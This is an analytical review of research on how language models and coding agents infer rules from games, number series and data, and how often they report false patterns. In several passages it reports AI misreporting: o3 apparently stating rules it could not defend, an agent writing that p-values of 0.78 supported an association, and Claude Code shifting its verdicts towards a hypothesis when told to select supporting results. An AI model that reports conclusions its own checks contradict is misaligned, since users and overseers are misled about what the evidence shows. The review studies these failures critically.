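For the chess rule that ends with two vertical squares, Jin and colleagues write that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reach 55–65% and the reasoning models stay below 25%. But their detailed results show a smaller gap, with DeepSeek-V3 at 48% and DeepSeek-R1 at 34%. The averages below cover all six rules of each kind.

| Chess | Type | Two vertical squares | All special rules | All normal rules |
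|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | non-reasoning | 56.7% | 41.3% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | non-reasoning | 48.0% | 30.6% | 92.6% |
| o3 | reasoning | 21.3% | 17.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | reasoning | 34.0% | 13.7% | 95.6% |
| Grok 3 Mini | reasoning | 20.7% | 10.6% | 99.0% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 13.3% | 8.6% | 98.8% |

The reasoning models did about as well as the other models on normal rules and much worse on special ones. Jin and colleagues report similar gaps in the other three games.

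Ishikawa and colleagues found almost the opposite with nearly ordered number series, where the reasoning models did much better. Part of the reason may be that Ishikawa and colleagues accepted any rule that agreed with the data, whereas the game study required the rule its researchers had in mind.

### When another rule fits the same moves

The transcripts give only the start and end of each chess move, so different rules can produce the same move. In one example, a piece moves in a straight line, then one square diagonally. Given the move from c3 to f4, the model answered that the piece moves in a straight line, then one square vertically. Jin and colleagues present this as correct reasoning with a misstated conclusion.

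The stated rule explains the move, since going from c3 to f3 and then up one square ends on f4. The chain made a mistake earlier when it described a diagonal step from f3 to g4, because the piece landed on f4. Under the hidden rule, the piece goes from c3 to e3, then diagonally to f4.

The two rules differ only when the piece starts a move by going up or down the board. If each move is equally likely to start sideways, a piece that moves three times will start all three sideways about one time in eight. The judge would then reject an answer that fits everything the model saw, so even a model that tests its rules carefully could lose points. Nobody has counted how many failures are of this kind.

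Errors in the transcripts could have the same effect. In a sample poker entry, a pair of threes beats a pair of fours. A sample blackjack entry counts the ace as 11 and gives the total of 5, 3, ace, 2 and 9 as 20, when it should be 30. If the test transcripts contain similar mistakes, a model that checks every line might reject the correct rule.

### The types of error

Jin and colleagues sorted failed chains from three reasoning models into five types:

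- **Invented rule**: nothing in the transcript suggests the rule.
- **Overgeneralisation**: the model extends a pattern from a few moves too far.
- **Misplaced arithmetic**: the model calculates with things that are not really numerical, such as card suits.
- **Breakdown**: the model splits the task into irrelevant questions.
- **Summary error**: the model reasons correctly but states the wrong conclusion.

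The table shows the shares for DeepSeek-R1 in chess, then for the three models combined in each game.

| Share of failures | DeepSeek-R1, chess | Chess | Poker | Dice | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | 17.2% | 16.0% | 19.1% | 14.6% | 19.9% |
| Overgeneralisation | 22.3% | 24.4% | 15.5% | 17.2% | 20.9% |
| Misplaced arithmetic | 47.4% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Breakdown | 5.8% | 4.7% | 12.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% |
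| Summary error | 7.3% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 4.7% |

In one chess example, misplaced arithmetic carried through the model's chain of thought. Under the hidden rule, a move ends with two vertical squares. The model noted differences of (2, 8) and (2, 11) between start and end squares, but missed the clue in the repeated 2. It then calculated that a move from b1 to i3 covers a distance of √(7² + 2²) ≈ 7.28, and concluded that the piece can reach any square within a distance of about 8. The (2, 11) move it had already noted contradicts this, because it covers a distance of about 11.2.

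In a breakdown example with the same hidden rule, the model began by looking for prime numbers and decided that the destination's column and row numbers must add up to a prime. The move it was examining ended on e4, where the sum is 5 + 4 = 9, which is not prime.

Both answers are contradicted rules, which are a kind of false pattern. Invented rules are false patterns by definition, but overgeneralisations are less clear because a rule can be too broad and still agree with every move. All five types of error are also misses rather than false alarms, because every transcript contained a rule that the model failed to identify. The errors therefore show what a model may put in place of a difficult rule, but not how often it would report a rule if there were none.

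### How far to trust the error counts

The chess error counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Those figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 got about 817 of 1,800 chess rules wrong, but the error table lists 1,109 failures. For Grok 3 Mini, the numbers are 814 and 1,333. The researchers may have given some failures several labels or included repeated runs.

Two annotators independently labelled 100 outputs as breakdown, solving or summary errors and agreed on 90. Solving errors include invented rules, overgeneralisations and misplaced arithmetic, but Jin and colleagues report no agreement figures for these subtypes.

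The high share of misplaced arithmetic is also puzzling in the dice game, where all four special rules depend on prime totals, prime dice, alternating odd and even numbers, or a difference of one. A model has to do some arithmetic to find these rules. The error table covers only failures, so it does not show whether arithmetic was less common in successful chains.

### A mathematical model of a drifting belief

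Jin and colleagues explain these failures with a model in which each reasoning step moves a belief towards or away from the truth. They represent the true answer as a point and measure the error as the gap between the belief and that point. The error changes according to

e_k = (1 − γα)e_(k−1) − γε,

where

- e_k is the error after step k, and e_(k−1) is the error before it
- α is the alignment, between −1 and 1, which measures how well the question asked at this step targets the remaining error
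- γ is the step size, between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the new evidence changes the belief
- ε is random noise in the answer to that question

For example, suppose γ is 0.5, the error starts at 1 and there is no noise. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 if α is 0.8, or by 1.1 if α is −0.2.

| Error after | α = 0.8 | α = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.600 | 1.100 |
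| Step 2 | 0.360 | 1.210 |
| Step 3 | 0.216 | 1.331 |

Good questions bring the belief closer to the truth, while misleading ones push it further away. If the first question is misleading (α = −0.2) but the next three are good (α = 0.8), the error grows to 1.1 and then falls to about 0.24. The model therefore predicts that a chain recovers from an early mistake if its later questions are good.

A wrong rule would persist only if it made the later questions worse. For instance, a chain that has started measuring distances might keep measuring them. Jin and colleagues assume that the alignment varies independently from step to step, which excludes this effect. They also report no estimates of α or γ from actual chains. A more direct test would be to insert a wrong rule early in a chain and count how often the model abandons it.

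### Whether a single best chain length follows

Jin and colleagues' proof does not work. It is meant to show that the expected squared error always falls until the chain reaches a single best length and then rises, forming a U-shaped curve.

Suppose that γ and α are constant and the noise is independent at each step, with an average squared size of σ². Writing ρ for 1 − γα, the expected squared error E_N after N steps is

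E_N = ρ²E_(N−1) + γ²σ².

If ρ is between 0 and 1, this has the solution

E_N = L + (E_0 − L)ρ^(2N), with L = γ²σ²/(1 − ρ²).

The power ρ^(2N) shrinks towards zero, so the error moves steadily towards L, falling if it starts above L and rising if it starts below. With γ = 0.5, α = 0.8 and σ² = 0.64, an initial squared error of 1 falls to 0.52, 0.35 and 0.28, and approaches 0.25. With α = −0.2, it grows to 1.37, 1.82 and 2.36, and continues to grow. Neither curve is U-shaped. Letting α vary randomly and independently from step to step gives the same two possibilities.

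The proof wrongly assumes that the error due to noise grows without limit. Each step adds noise but also shrinks the noise from earlier steps, so for positive α the total stays bounded. The paper's own appendix gives the limit for constant γ. The proof then claims that the slope of the curve changes sign at a particular length, although the expression that determines the sign does not depend on length.

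A U-shaped curve is still possible under other assumptions. In the example, if the alignment dropped from 0.8 to −0.2 after the third step, the squared error would rise from 0.28 to about 0.50 at the fourth. Chains might get worse this way when a model runs out of useful questions, but that would need separate evidence. The failed proof doesn't settle whether overlong chains do harm in practice. The experiments on reasoning length test that more directly.

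### Other explanations for the gap

Three of the four reasoning models are much smaller than the chat models they were compared with. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, the tested DeepSeek-R1 is a distilled version of the same size, and Grok 3 Mini is a smaller version of Grok 3. Their low scores could come from their size rather than their reasoning.

The conference version adds better comparisons. The May 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 16.8% on the special chess rules, compared with 30.6% for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o1 averaged 16.9%, compared with 41.3% for GPT-4o. Size therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though the models in each pair still differ in training.

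GPT-4o had the highest score in the table, but it also judged its own answers and may have favoured explanations worded like its own. Three people checked its verdicts on 100 rules and agreed with all of them, which supports its general accuracy as a judge. But o3 wrote all 100 rules, so the check didn't test whether GPT-4o favours its own answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed GPT-4o's average on the special rules, which went from 41.3% to 41.6%. This comparison could have separated the effect of reasoning from these other differences, but the added instruction was "First, extract the rule from the transcript. Then explain your reasoning." GPT-4o had to answer before reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of what reasoning beforehand would do.

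The normal prompt also required every model to state a rule and forbade words such as "perhaps", so when a model had found two equally good rules, its answer could not show that they were tied.

### Other tests of rule-finding

There appears to be no published direct replication or rebuttal of the game study, and results from related tasks are mixed. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports limits of chain-of-thought prompting when a model has to infer a pattern from examples.

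Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested ten models on puzzles that involved translating an unfamiliar language using a few example sentences. Nine did worse when told to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 45.2%, but GPT-4o's hardly changed (59.2% to 58.8%). The comparison slightly favours the ordinary prompt, because its scores are the better of two versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also wrote out steps even without being asked, so their results don't cleanly compare reasoning with direct answers.

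*MatheMagic* (2025) shows that reasoning models are not generally bad at finding unfamiliar rules. Models had to infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples. With eight examples, GPT-5 answered 73.3% of the test questions correctly, the small GPT-5-nano 61.4%, and GPT-4o-mini 40.3%. With 512 examples, GPT-5 reached 87.2% and GPT-4o-mini 47.2%. These models differ in more than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared the same model with thinking on and off and found mixed effects on tasks with individual characters.

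Finding a rule is also not quite the same as stating it. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that described the hidden rules better tended to play more efficiently, but the correlation was only moderate (0.54, compared with 0.85 for people). Some models may have played well by recalling similar examples without working out the rule. The game study by Jin and colleagues tested only whether models could state the rules.

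### Prompts that give the reasoning a structure

Jin and colleagues tried three prompts to improve the reasoning models' chains. In the decomposition prompt, they told the model to list the pieces or cards, propose rules and check them. The solving prompt was meant to discourage misplaced arithmetic. In the third, they limited the output to 1,000 tokens and told the model to stop once the answer was clear. The table gives average accuracy on the six special chess rules.

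| | No added prompt | Decomposition | Solving | 1,000-token limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17.1% | 22.3% | 45.1% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.3% | 16.6% | 41.2% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10.6% | 13.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 29.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.6% | 10.3% | 22.9% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

The solving prompt helped most, and the two weakest models scored slightly higher with it alone than when it was combined with the others. Only o3 clearly passed the 41.3% that GPT-4o reached without help. The token limit was the study's closest test of whether shorter chains work better. It raised o3's average by 13 points and DeepSeek-R1's by three, but the instruction to be clear and concise may have contributed.

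The gains are hard to interpret because the prompts contain hints. Jin and colleagues describe the solving prompt as using worked examples, but it is a general script for thinking about a game. It mentions pieces that move diagonally, elements that swap position, "alternating colors" and changes "centered around a pivot". These resemble several of the hidden rules, including the mirror-image jump in chess. The decomposition prompt gives a sequence of primes as an example of a shared property, which matches a special rule in poker.

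A fairer test would use prompts without such hints and give them to the non-reasoning models too. On 20 competition maths problems, where hints about games are less useful, all three prompts together raised o3's score from 9 to 13, though with so few problems the gain could be chance.

Worked examples did help in the translation puzzles. Ramji and Ramji had a model identify related languages and write example puzzles in them, then solve the original puzzle with these examples in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 66.9%, about eight points above its chain-of-thought score. The much weaker Aya-23-35B scored 23.5% with an ordinary prompt but 15.4% with its own examples, so the method depends on the model knowing enough to write useful examples.

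Another approach is to prompt the model to consider the opposite of its current idea. *Failing to Falsify* tested this on two reasoning models with four types of number rule. Success rose in six of the eight model-rule combinations and stayed the same in the other two. The largest gains were 20 points, for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 on rules about order and rules about odd and even numbers.

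## How candidate patterns are checked, in the chain and with code

GPT-4.1 described 5, 8, 14, 24, 31 as alternately adding 3 and 6, although a few sums are enough to show that this rule fails. Reasoning models stated other rules that were just as easy to refute.

A model may skip checking a candidate rule, check it badly, or find that the rule fails and report it anyway. Requiring a check in the prompt can help with skipped checks, and better tools can help with bad ones, but neither helps much when the model reports a rule it found to fail. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models that analyse data. It separates intelligence, the ability to find the truth, from integrity, which an analyst lacks if something other than the evidence shapes the conclusion.

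### o3's verdicts on its own rules

Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that o3 reports rules it knows to be wrong. In their study, o3 both gave answers and judged them, and it accepted only 52 of its own 100 answers for the unrestricted random series. Of those 52, 28 were statements that the series was random, so o3 accepted 24 of the 72 rules it had asserted.

This does not establish what o3 knew while it was answering. It judged in a separate session, without its earlier reasoning, and the judging prompt disclosed that the series had been generated at random. It also only had to test a rule when judging, whereas it had to search for one when answering.

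The disclosure may have distorted some verdicts. In the preliminary trial, o4-mini classified three descriptions of the series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 as calling it random, although all three gave a rule. It may have mistaken the prompt's information about the series for part of the description.

The same trial gives better evidence of whether models can do the check at all. Ishikawa and colleagues marked eight of its 21 descriptions as incorrect, and all five models judged them.

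| Verdicts on eight incorrect rules | Rejected | Accepted | Classified as "random" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 1 | 0 |

In seven of the eight cases, the model that had written the rule rejected it. The exception was a rule from o4-mini, which it classified as "random". Even the two non-reasoning models rejected most of the rules, perhaps because the judging prompt asked for the verdict at the end of the output, which left room for arithmetic. Eight rules are a small sample, and knowing that a series was random may have made rejection easier. But two of the eight rules described a nearly arithmetic series, and the models that wrote them, GPT-4.1 and o3, rejected those too. An inability to do the arithmetic therefore probably explains few of the simpler contradicted rules.

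Rules with several parts are harder to check. The rule o4-mini gave for the sequence 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 was that the terms after the first alternate between squares of consecutive odd numbers and multiples of three whose other factor is "a successive odd prime". GPT-4.1, Llama and Gemini all accepted this. But the two squares, 9 and 25, are adjacent, so the terms don't alternate, and the other factors, 11 and 17, are not successive primes because 13 lies between them. Ishikawa and colleagues suspect that o3 and o4-mini also approved some of their own more exotic ideas, such as those about tarot, because the models were poorly equipped to evaluate them.

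The prompt that allowed for randomness provides further evidence that o3 sometimes reported rules it could not defend. It reduced o3's rejected rules from 48 to 6 in 100 without helping with the arithmetic. Gemini's rejected rules barely changed in number, so skipped or bad checks remain the more likely explanation for that model. The prompt could also have led o3 to check more carefully or stop searching sooner. Only o3's reasoning could help distinguish these explanations, and Ishikawa and colleagues report just the one-sentence answers.

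### Checking only the terms that suggested the rule

Several of the contradicted rules fit the beginning of a series. GPT-4.1's rule about adding 3 and 6 fits the first three terms of its series, and o3's rule about reversing digits fits only the first step of 54, 74, 24, 5, 23. A model that checks a rule against the same terms it derived the rule from will find that it works, so a useful test needs a term that wasn't used to form the rule.

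Wason's 1960 puzzle brings out a related habit in people. An experimenter told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule. Participants then proposed other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fit. The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order".

Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers must rise by two. If they propose 8, 10, 12, the answer is "yes", which fits the guess. The answer to 1, 2, 3 is also "yes", but this refutes the guess because those numbers rise by one. Participants who only try examples that fit their guess never find out that the rule is broader. Psychologists call this preference for supporting evidence confirmation bias.

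*Failing to Falsify* recounts that only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 eventually found the correct rule. Those who were right the first time had proposed 1.79 sets that broke their current guess for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

Testing an example that fits the guess can reveal that the guess is wrong. If the guess is "even numbers" and the rule is "even numbers below 20", then 30, 40, 50 fits the guess but gets a "no". Such tests can't reveal the error when the guess is narrower than the rule. *Failing to Falsify* acknowledges that these tests can be useful, but follows Wason's measure because its hidden rules are generally broad.

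### Thinking mode and the choice of tests

*Failing to Falsify* ran the game with language models for up to 45 rounds. In each round, the model stated its guess and then proposed a set of three numbers. Three Qwen3 models played with thinking mode both off and on, which makes this one of the few comparisons within the same model. The table converts the paper's ratios into shares of all tests.

| | Found the rule, thinking off → on | Tests that broke the model's own guess, off → on |
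|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% → 21% | 26% → 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 34% | 42% → 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% → 41% | 33% → 12% |

With thinking on, the models found more rules, but the share of their tests that were guess-breaking examples fell by about half or more. Each figure is based on 80 games, so only the smallest model's gain in success is clearly more than chance. The paper concludes that reduced confirmation bias does not explain the gains. The models may instead have considered more rules or made better use of the replies.

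Part of the drop in guess-breaking tests could come from fewer mistakes. A model that answers at once may make an arithmetic error while generating an example to fit its guess, and so produce one that breaks it. Thinking would prevent some of these errors, which would raise measured confirmation bias.

The paper also tested two prompts that psychologists developed for people. One told the model to pick a property of its last example and reverse it. The other asked it to find two complementary rules, DAX and MED, and each test was answered with one of these names instead of "yes" or "no". The paper reports that the prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, which matches the averages for the six models that used thinking. For the five that did not, the reversal prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, and the two-rule prompt lowered it to 13%. Mai and colleagues' distilled reasoning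 model likewise followed a counting procedure better than the ordinary chat models did. In both studies, instructions about how to check worked best for models trained to reason at length.

### Stopping the tests too early

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version of Wason's game. The model starts without an example, can test up to 30 sets of three numbers, and then has one attempt to state the rule as a line of Python. The benchmark has 50 rules.

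| | Rules found | Tests used per rule | Repeated tests per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 16.4 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini | 13 | 12.1 | 0.1 |
| o1-preview | 12 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 9 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 6 | 27.2 | 9.8 |

The top three scores are too close to rank the models, but the models used their tests differently. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, almost never repeated a test and stopped after an average of eight of its 30 tests. Banatt and colleagues conclude that the o1 models reasoned well from their evidence but collected too little of it. DeepSeek-V2.5 used nearly all its tests, but about a third repeated examples it had already tried.

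Models often made the mistake of seeking confirmation. For instance, after learning that three equal numbers always satisfy the rule, a model might try more sets of equal numbers. Equal numbers would also fit the rule x ≤ y ≤ z, so the model would learn more by testing that possibility with other sets, which could refute it.

To measure how informative the tests were, Banatt and colleagues generated 2,000 possible rules and eliminated those that each reply contradicted. Testing 4, 6, 8 after 2, 4, 6 eliminates few rules, while testing 0.01, −1, 100 eliminates many more. Even a perfect series of tests leaves several possible rules. For example, "x < y < z" and "x < y < z, unless x is 12" agree on almost every example, so a model also has to prefer the simpler rule, as in the length test for number series.

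These results cover models from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro later found the rule in 73% of games in *Failing to Falsify*, but that paper's version is much easier because models could guess after every test and any correct guess counted. Both versions of the game always have a rule to find, so they can reveal poor checking but not whether models see a rule where none exists.

### When someone asks the model to look again

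Self-correction means revising an answer without outside feedback on whether it was right. The verdicts in the preliminary number-series trial suggest that models can recognise many of their own bad rules when asked whether a rule holds. Getting a model to start that check itself is harder, and asking it to look again can hint that the rule is wrong.

Kucharski's undated blog post *The era of the statisticAIn?* describes such a case. He simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural indicators, all random noise, and asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code whether the data contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code reported that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a correlation of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.019. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real relationship.

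Kucharski then asked whether the analysis was robust and added, "You've compared a lot of things." Claude counted about 25 tests, applied the Bonferroni correction by multiplying the p-value of 0.019 by 25, got 0.475, and withdrew the finding. The correction was sound, but Claude, which already knew how to correct for multiple tests, did so only after Kucharski mentioned them.

A fair test would challenge true and false findings with the same neutral question. Otherwise, a model that retracts whatever a user doubts would look good at self-correction, though it would also abandon real patterns.

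Training may help. *Failing to Falsify* fine-tuned models to behave as if they had received the two prompts about counterexamples. The models then showed less confirmation bias in a different discovery task and got better at correcting wrong solutions to maths problems. A full assessment of self-correction would also have to count the correct solutions that a model makes wrong by revising them.

### What the written chain can reveal

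Reading a model's chain of thought may not reveal whether the model skipped a check or ignored one, because the chain isn't necessarily a complete record of how the model reached its answer. A chain could contain a check that had no influence on the answer, and a model could discard a rule without writing down why. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written check by editing the chain. If they change "the fourth term should be 40, but it is 25" to "the fourth term is 40, as expected", a model that relies on the check should become more likely to keep the rule. If the answer stays the same whatever the check's result, the check had no effect on it. Interrupted chains give related evidence. In one that Chegini and colleagues studied, the probability of "unsafe" rose sharply as the text grew, which suggests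 that the writing affected the verdict, though not that it contained every reason for it.

The 2-4-6 results depend on the model's stated guess being its real hypothesis, which is a mild form of faithfulness. *Failing to Falsify* examined this in an appendix and found that the stated guess generally reflected the model's current hypothesis.

A report can also present accurate calculations but draw a conclusion that isn't based on them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analysed the same survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed when it was prompted to select results that supported the hypothesis, but the share of its verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%.

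The agent was following an instruction, so this is not a spontaneous error. The data are also real, and nobody knows the right verdict for certain. Still, checking only the calculations would miss what changed. Anyone who read only the verdicts would have concluded that the evidence had reversed.

### Moving the check into code

A model that can run code doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. A short program can apply a proposed rule to each term and report the first term that doesn't fit. If the model acts on the output, this eliminates rules that the terms contradict, but not rules that fit them by accident.

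The model still chooses which tests to run and what to say about the results. Code also makes it easy to run many tests. With 25 independent tests on pure noise, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 72%, and the chance of at least one as low as Kucharski's 0.019 is about 38%. An agent that runs all 25 tests correctly and reports the strongest result will therefore often report a false pattern.

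Choosing the right test is a separate skill. *Fisher-R1* (2026) introduces P-Bench, which gives agents a real dataset and a hypothesis, then compares their method, p-value and decision with those of a reference analysis. The paper reports that current agents may make subtle inference errors even when the task is well defined.

### Giving an agent data with the signal removed

The clearest test of false alarms is to give an agent data that contain no relationship. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) took 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and shuffled every column independently, which keeps the values in each column but breaks the connections between columns. The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex with high reasoning effort, wrote and ran its own analysis, then gave a score from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). It analysed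 each dataset 100 times with the columns shuffled and 100 times in the original order.

Rewolinski and colleagues give no overall rate of false findings, but their averages set limits on it. If the scores have mean m and standard deviation s, the share of runs that score 50 or more cannot exceed

s² / (s² + (50 − m)²).

The last column of the table applies this formula. It gives ceilings, and the true rates could be much lower.

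| Research question | Mean score, real data | Mean score, shuffled data | Most "yes" answers possible, shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors' beauty and teaching ratings | 70 | 7 | 2% |
| Student-teacher ratio and school performance | 56 | 17 | 10% |
| Feminine hurricane names and precautions | 28 | 21 | 3% |
| Footballers' skin tone and red cards | 64 | 23 | 4% |
| Contests between capuchin groups | 30 | 25 | 3% |
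| Simplified web pages and dyslexia | 21 | 25 | 4% |
| Tooth loss in humans and other primates | 94 | 27 | 33% |
| Gender and mortgage approval | 53 | 30 | 8% |
| Nut-cracking by chimpanzees | 70 | 30 | 24% |
| Having children and extramarital affairs | 21 | 30 | 49% |
| Children's reliance on social information | 34 | 32 | 54% |

The average answer to shuffled data was "no" for every question, and for six of the 11, at most 8% of runs could have produced a "yes". This is much better than the record on random number series. A few false alarms are unavoidable, because a test that treats p-values below 0.05 as significant produces them 5% of the time. The last two questions are the most worrying, because their scores varied so widely that up to about half of the runs could have produced false findings.

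The prompt's wording probably helped, because it included instructions to take statistical significance into account and to answer "no" when evidence of a relationship was lacking. Kucharski had asked for interesting patterns, which can lead the agent to find some. Rewolinski and colleagues did not test their shuffled datasets with such a request, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from wording.

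They did add a statement to some prompts claiming a strong prior belief that the answer was "yes" or "no". These two statements were among five changes that should not affect a competent analysis. Another added irrelevant columns, and the other two altered the column names. On each real dataset, the choice of change explained less than 6% of the variation in the agent's scores. Stating a belief therefore seems to have had far less effect than the explicit instruction in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* to select supporting results.

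The experiment shows that false findings can occur even when an agent has high reasoning effort and runs code. It cannot show whether more reasoning or better tools reduce them, because the agent always worked under these conditions.

### How shuffled data became a "yes"

Rewolinski and colleagues read the analyses that gave a strong "yes" to shuffled data and traced most of them to two kinds of error. In one, the agent misread its own statistics. For the question about affairs, it found that 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. Its two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, so chance alone would usually produce a larger difference. The agent still wrote that the data provided evidence of an association, and it gave a score of 80.

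Here the agent ran the check and the code returned a clear result, but the agent's conclusion did not follow from it. The agent cited the p-values as if they supported the claim, so it may have misunderstood them. We cannot rule out from the text alone that it had settled on "yes" for another reason.

The other kind of error was to try several analyses and rely on the most favourable. The question about social information was whether children's reliance on it, and their preference for the majority's choice, vary with culture and age. The agent found no effect of age on either behaviour and no effect of location on reliance. But some locations differed in how often children followed the majority (the smallest p-value was about 0.006), and the agent gave a "qualified yes" of 70.

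Comparing seven of the eight locations with the eighth, for two behaviours, makes 14 comparisons. Multiplying the p-value of 0.006 by 14 to correct for this gives 0.084, which is above the 0.05 threshold. The fact that several locations differed at once is also weak evidence, because they were all compared with the same reference location. If that location happened to be unusual, several comparisons would look significant together.

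### Review by a second agent

Rewolinski and colleagues also tested whether an agent could spot an unreliable conclusion by reviewing it. A second copy of GPT-5.2-Codex read the code, the result and the explanation, but could not run any analysis. It estimated how many of 100 repeated analyses would score higher than the one it was reviewing, and the researchers compared its estimate with the actual runs.

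The correlation between estimated and actual shares was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70 regardless of the true share. Rewolinski and colleagues call such self-assessment nearly uninformative when there is no signal.

However, the task was harder than spotting an error. On several of the shuffled datasets, most scores were within a few points of each other, so a difference of two or three points could move a run from the middle of the ranking to near the top. A reviewer who failed to predict such a change in rank could still notice that a p-value of 0.78 is not significant. The experiment did not ask the reviewer whether the conclusion followed from the statistics, a question that would be closer to the checks that failed.

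### Controls, corrections and fresh data

Shuffling the data can also test a particular finding. If an agent says "yes" about as often after shuffling has removed the signal, its "yes" to the real data means little. Scientists call this a negative control. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, trace the idea to Francis Bacon, whose table of absence listed cases where a property should not appear. They argue that generative AI makes negative controls more important because persuasive accounts are now so easy to produce.

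Rewolinski and colleagues turn the idea into two checks. The agent's average score on the real data must be significantly above 50, and its scores on real and shuffled data must overlap little. They measure the overlap as

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx,

where each f is the distribution of scores. The result is 0 if the two distributions are entirely separate and 1 if they are identical, and the researchers set the limit at 0.2.

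Five datasets passed both checks and five failed both. The mortgage and school datasets had similar average scores, 53 and 56, but overlaps of 0.10 and 0.28, so the mortgage finding passed and the school finding failed. Both would have passed with a slightly higher overlap limit of 0.3. For each of the 11 questions, at least one run on the real data gave a "yes", so a user who ran the agent only once could have received a positive answer to any of them.

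A finding can pass this check without being important. When the researchers replaced the shuffled data with simulated data in which the predictors explained 1% of the variation in the outcome, the agent's average answer to the football and mortgage questions was already "yes".

In biology, random gene sets can serve the same purpose as shuffled data. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three radiation biology claims from KOSMOS, an autonomous research system, by comparing its results with those for random gene sets of the same size. One claim was well supported, one was plausible but unproven, and one was false. According to the paper, random sets are an imperfect control because genes in the same pathway tend to vary together. The test also reused the data that KOSMOS had analysed.

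Other researchers build a limit on false findings into the procedure. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, a system whose agents test a hypothesis by trying to refute it. POPPER aims to keep its false-alarm rate below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, and the paper treats the system's ability to detect real effects as meaningful only if that limit holds. The limit applies to the whole system, so running more tests must not raise the overall rate. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) similarly recommends using agents to try to refute hypotheses, because agents can produce publishable claims faster than anyone can verify them.

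Correcting for the number of tests is not always enough. When Kucharski gave the same noise to a new Claude Code session, it reported that women had 12.4 leisure activities a month and men 5.8, with a p-value of 0.0001. His 11 variables allow 45 comparisons that involve at least one behaviour, and multiplying the p-value by 45 gives 0.0045, which is still significant. The first session had searched the same data and named a much weaker result as the strongest, so at least one of the two analyses was probably incomplete or wrong. Kucharski does not pursue the discrepancy.

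Fresh data would give a better test of both results. If the agent stated its finding first and then tested it on 100 newly simulated people, a false pattern would reach a p-value below 0.05 in the predicted direction only about one time in 40, provided the test was sound. With real data, an analyst can get a similar safeguard by setting aside some records before the agent starts. The agent must not see those records until it has committed to a claim, and it can use them only once, because repeated attempts would make them part of the search.

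## Why models report a pattern instead of saying there is none

A model that has tried several rules and found that none holds up is likely to name one anyway if the question presupposes a pattern, or if training rewarded it for giving answers but never for saying that there is no pattern. Researchers have studied the effect of training mostly with unanswerable questions. Most reasoning models abstain from answering these less often than comparable chat models do. On random number series, however, the reasoning models answered "random" more often, so the finding applies only partly to random data.

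### Questions that take a pattern for granted

If a series has no regularity, a model asked to "explain the regularity" has to reject the assumption that one exists. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) calls such an assumption a false premise and distinguishes it from missing information. Its example of missing information is a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

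Ishikawa and colleagues suspect that models have an "implicit compulsion" to answer whatever the instruction asks. Their prompt that allowed for randomness had a large effect on four of the five models, which supports this.

Permission is not always enough, though, and it made little difference to Gemini. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Something besides the wording of the question must contribute, and training is the obvious candidate.

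### How scoring makes guessing pay

Suppose a model believes its best rule has a probability p of being right, and that a right answer scores 1 while a wrong answer or "no pattern" scores 0. Stating the rule has an expected score of p, compared with 0 for "no pattern", so guessing is better whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 5%.

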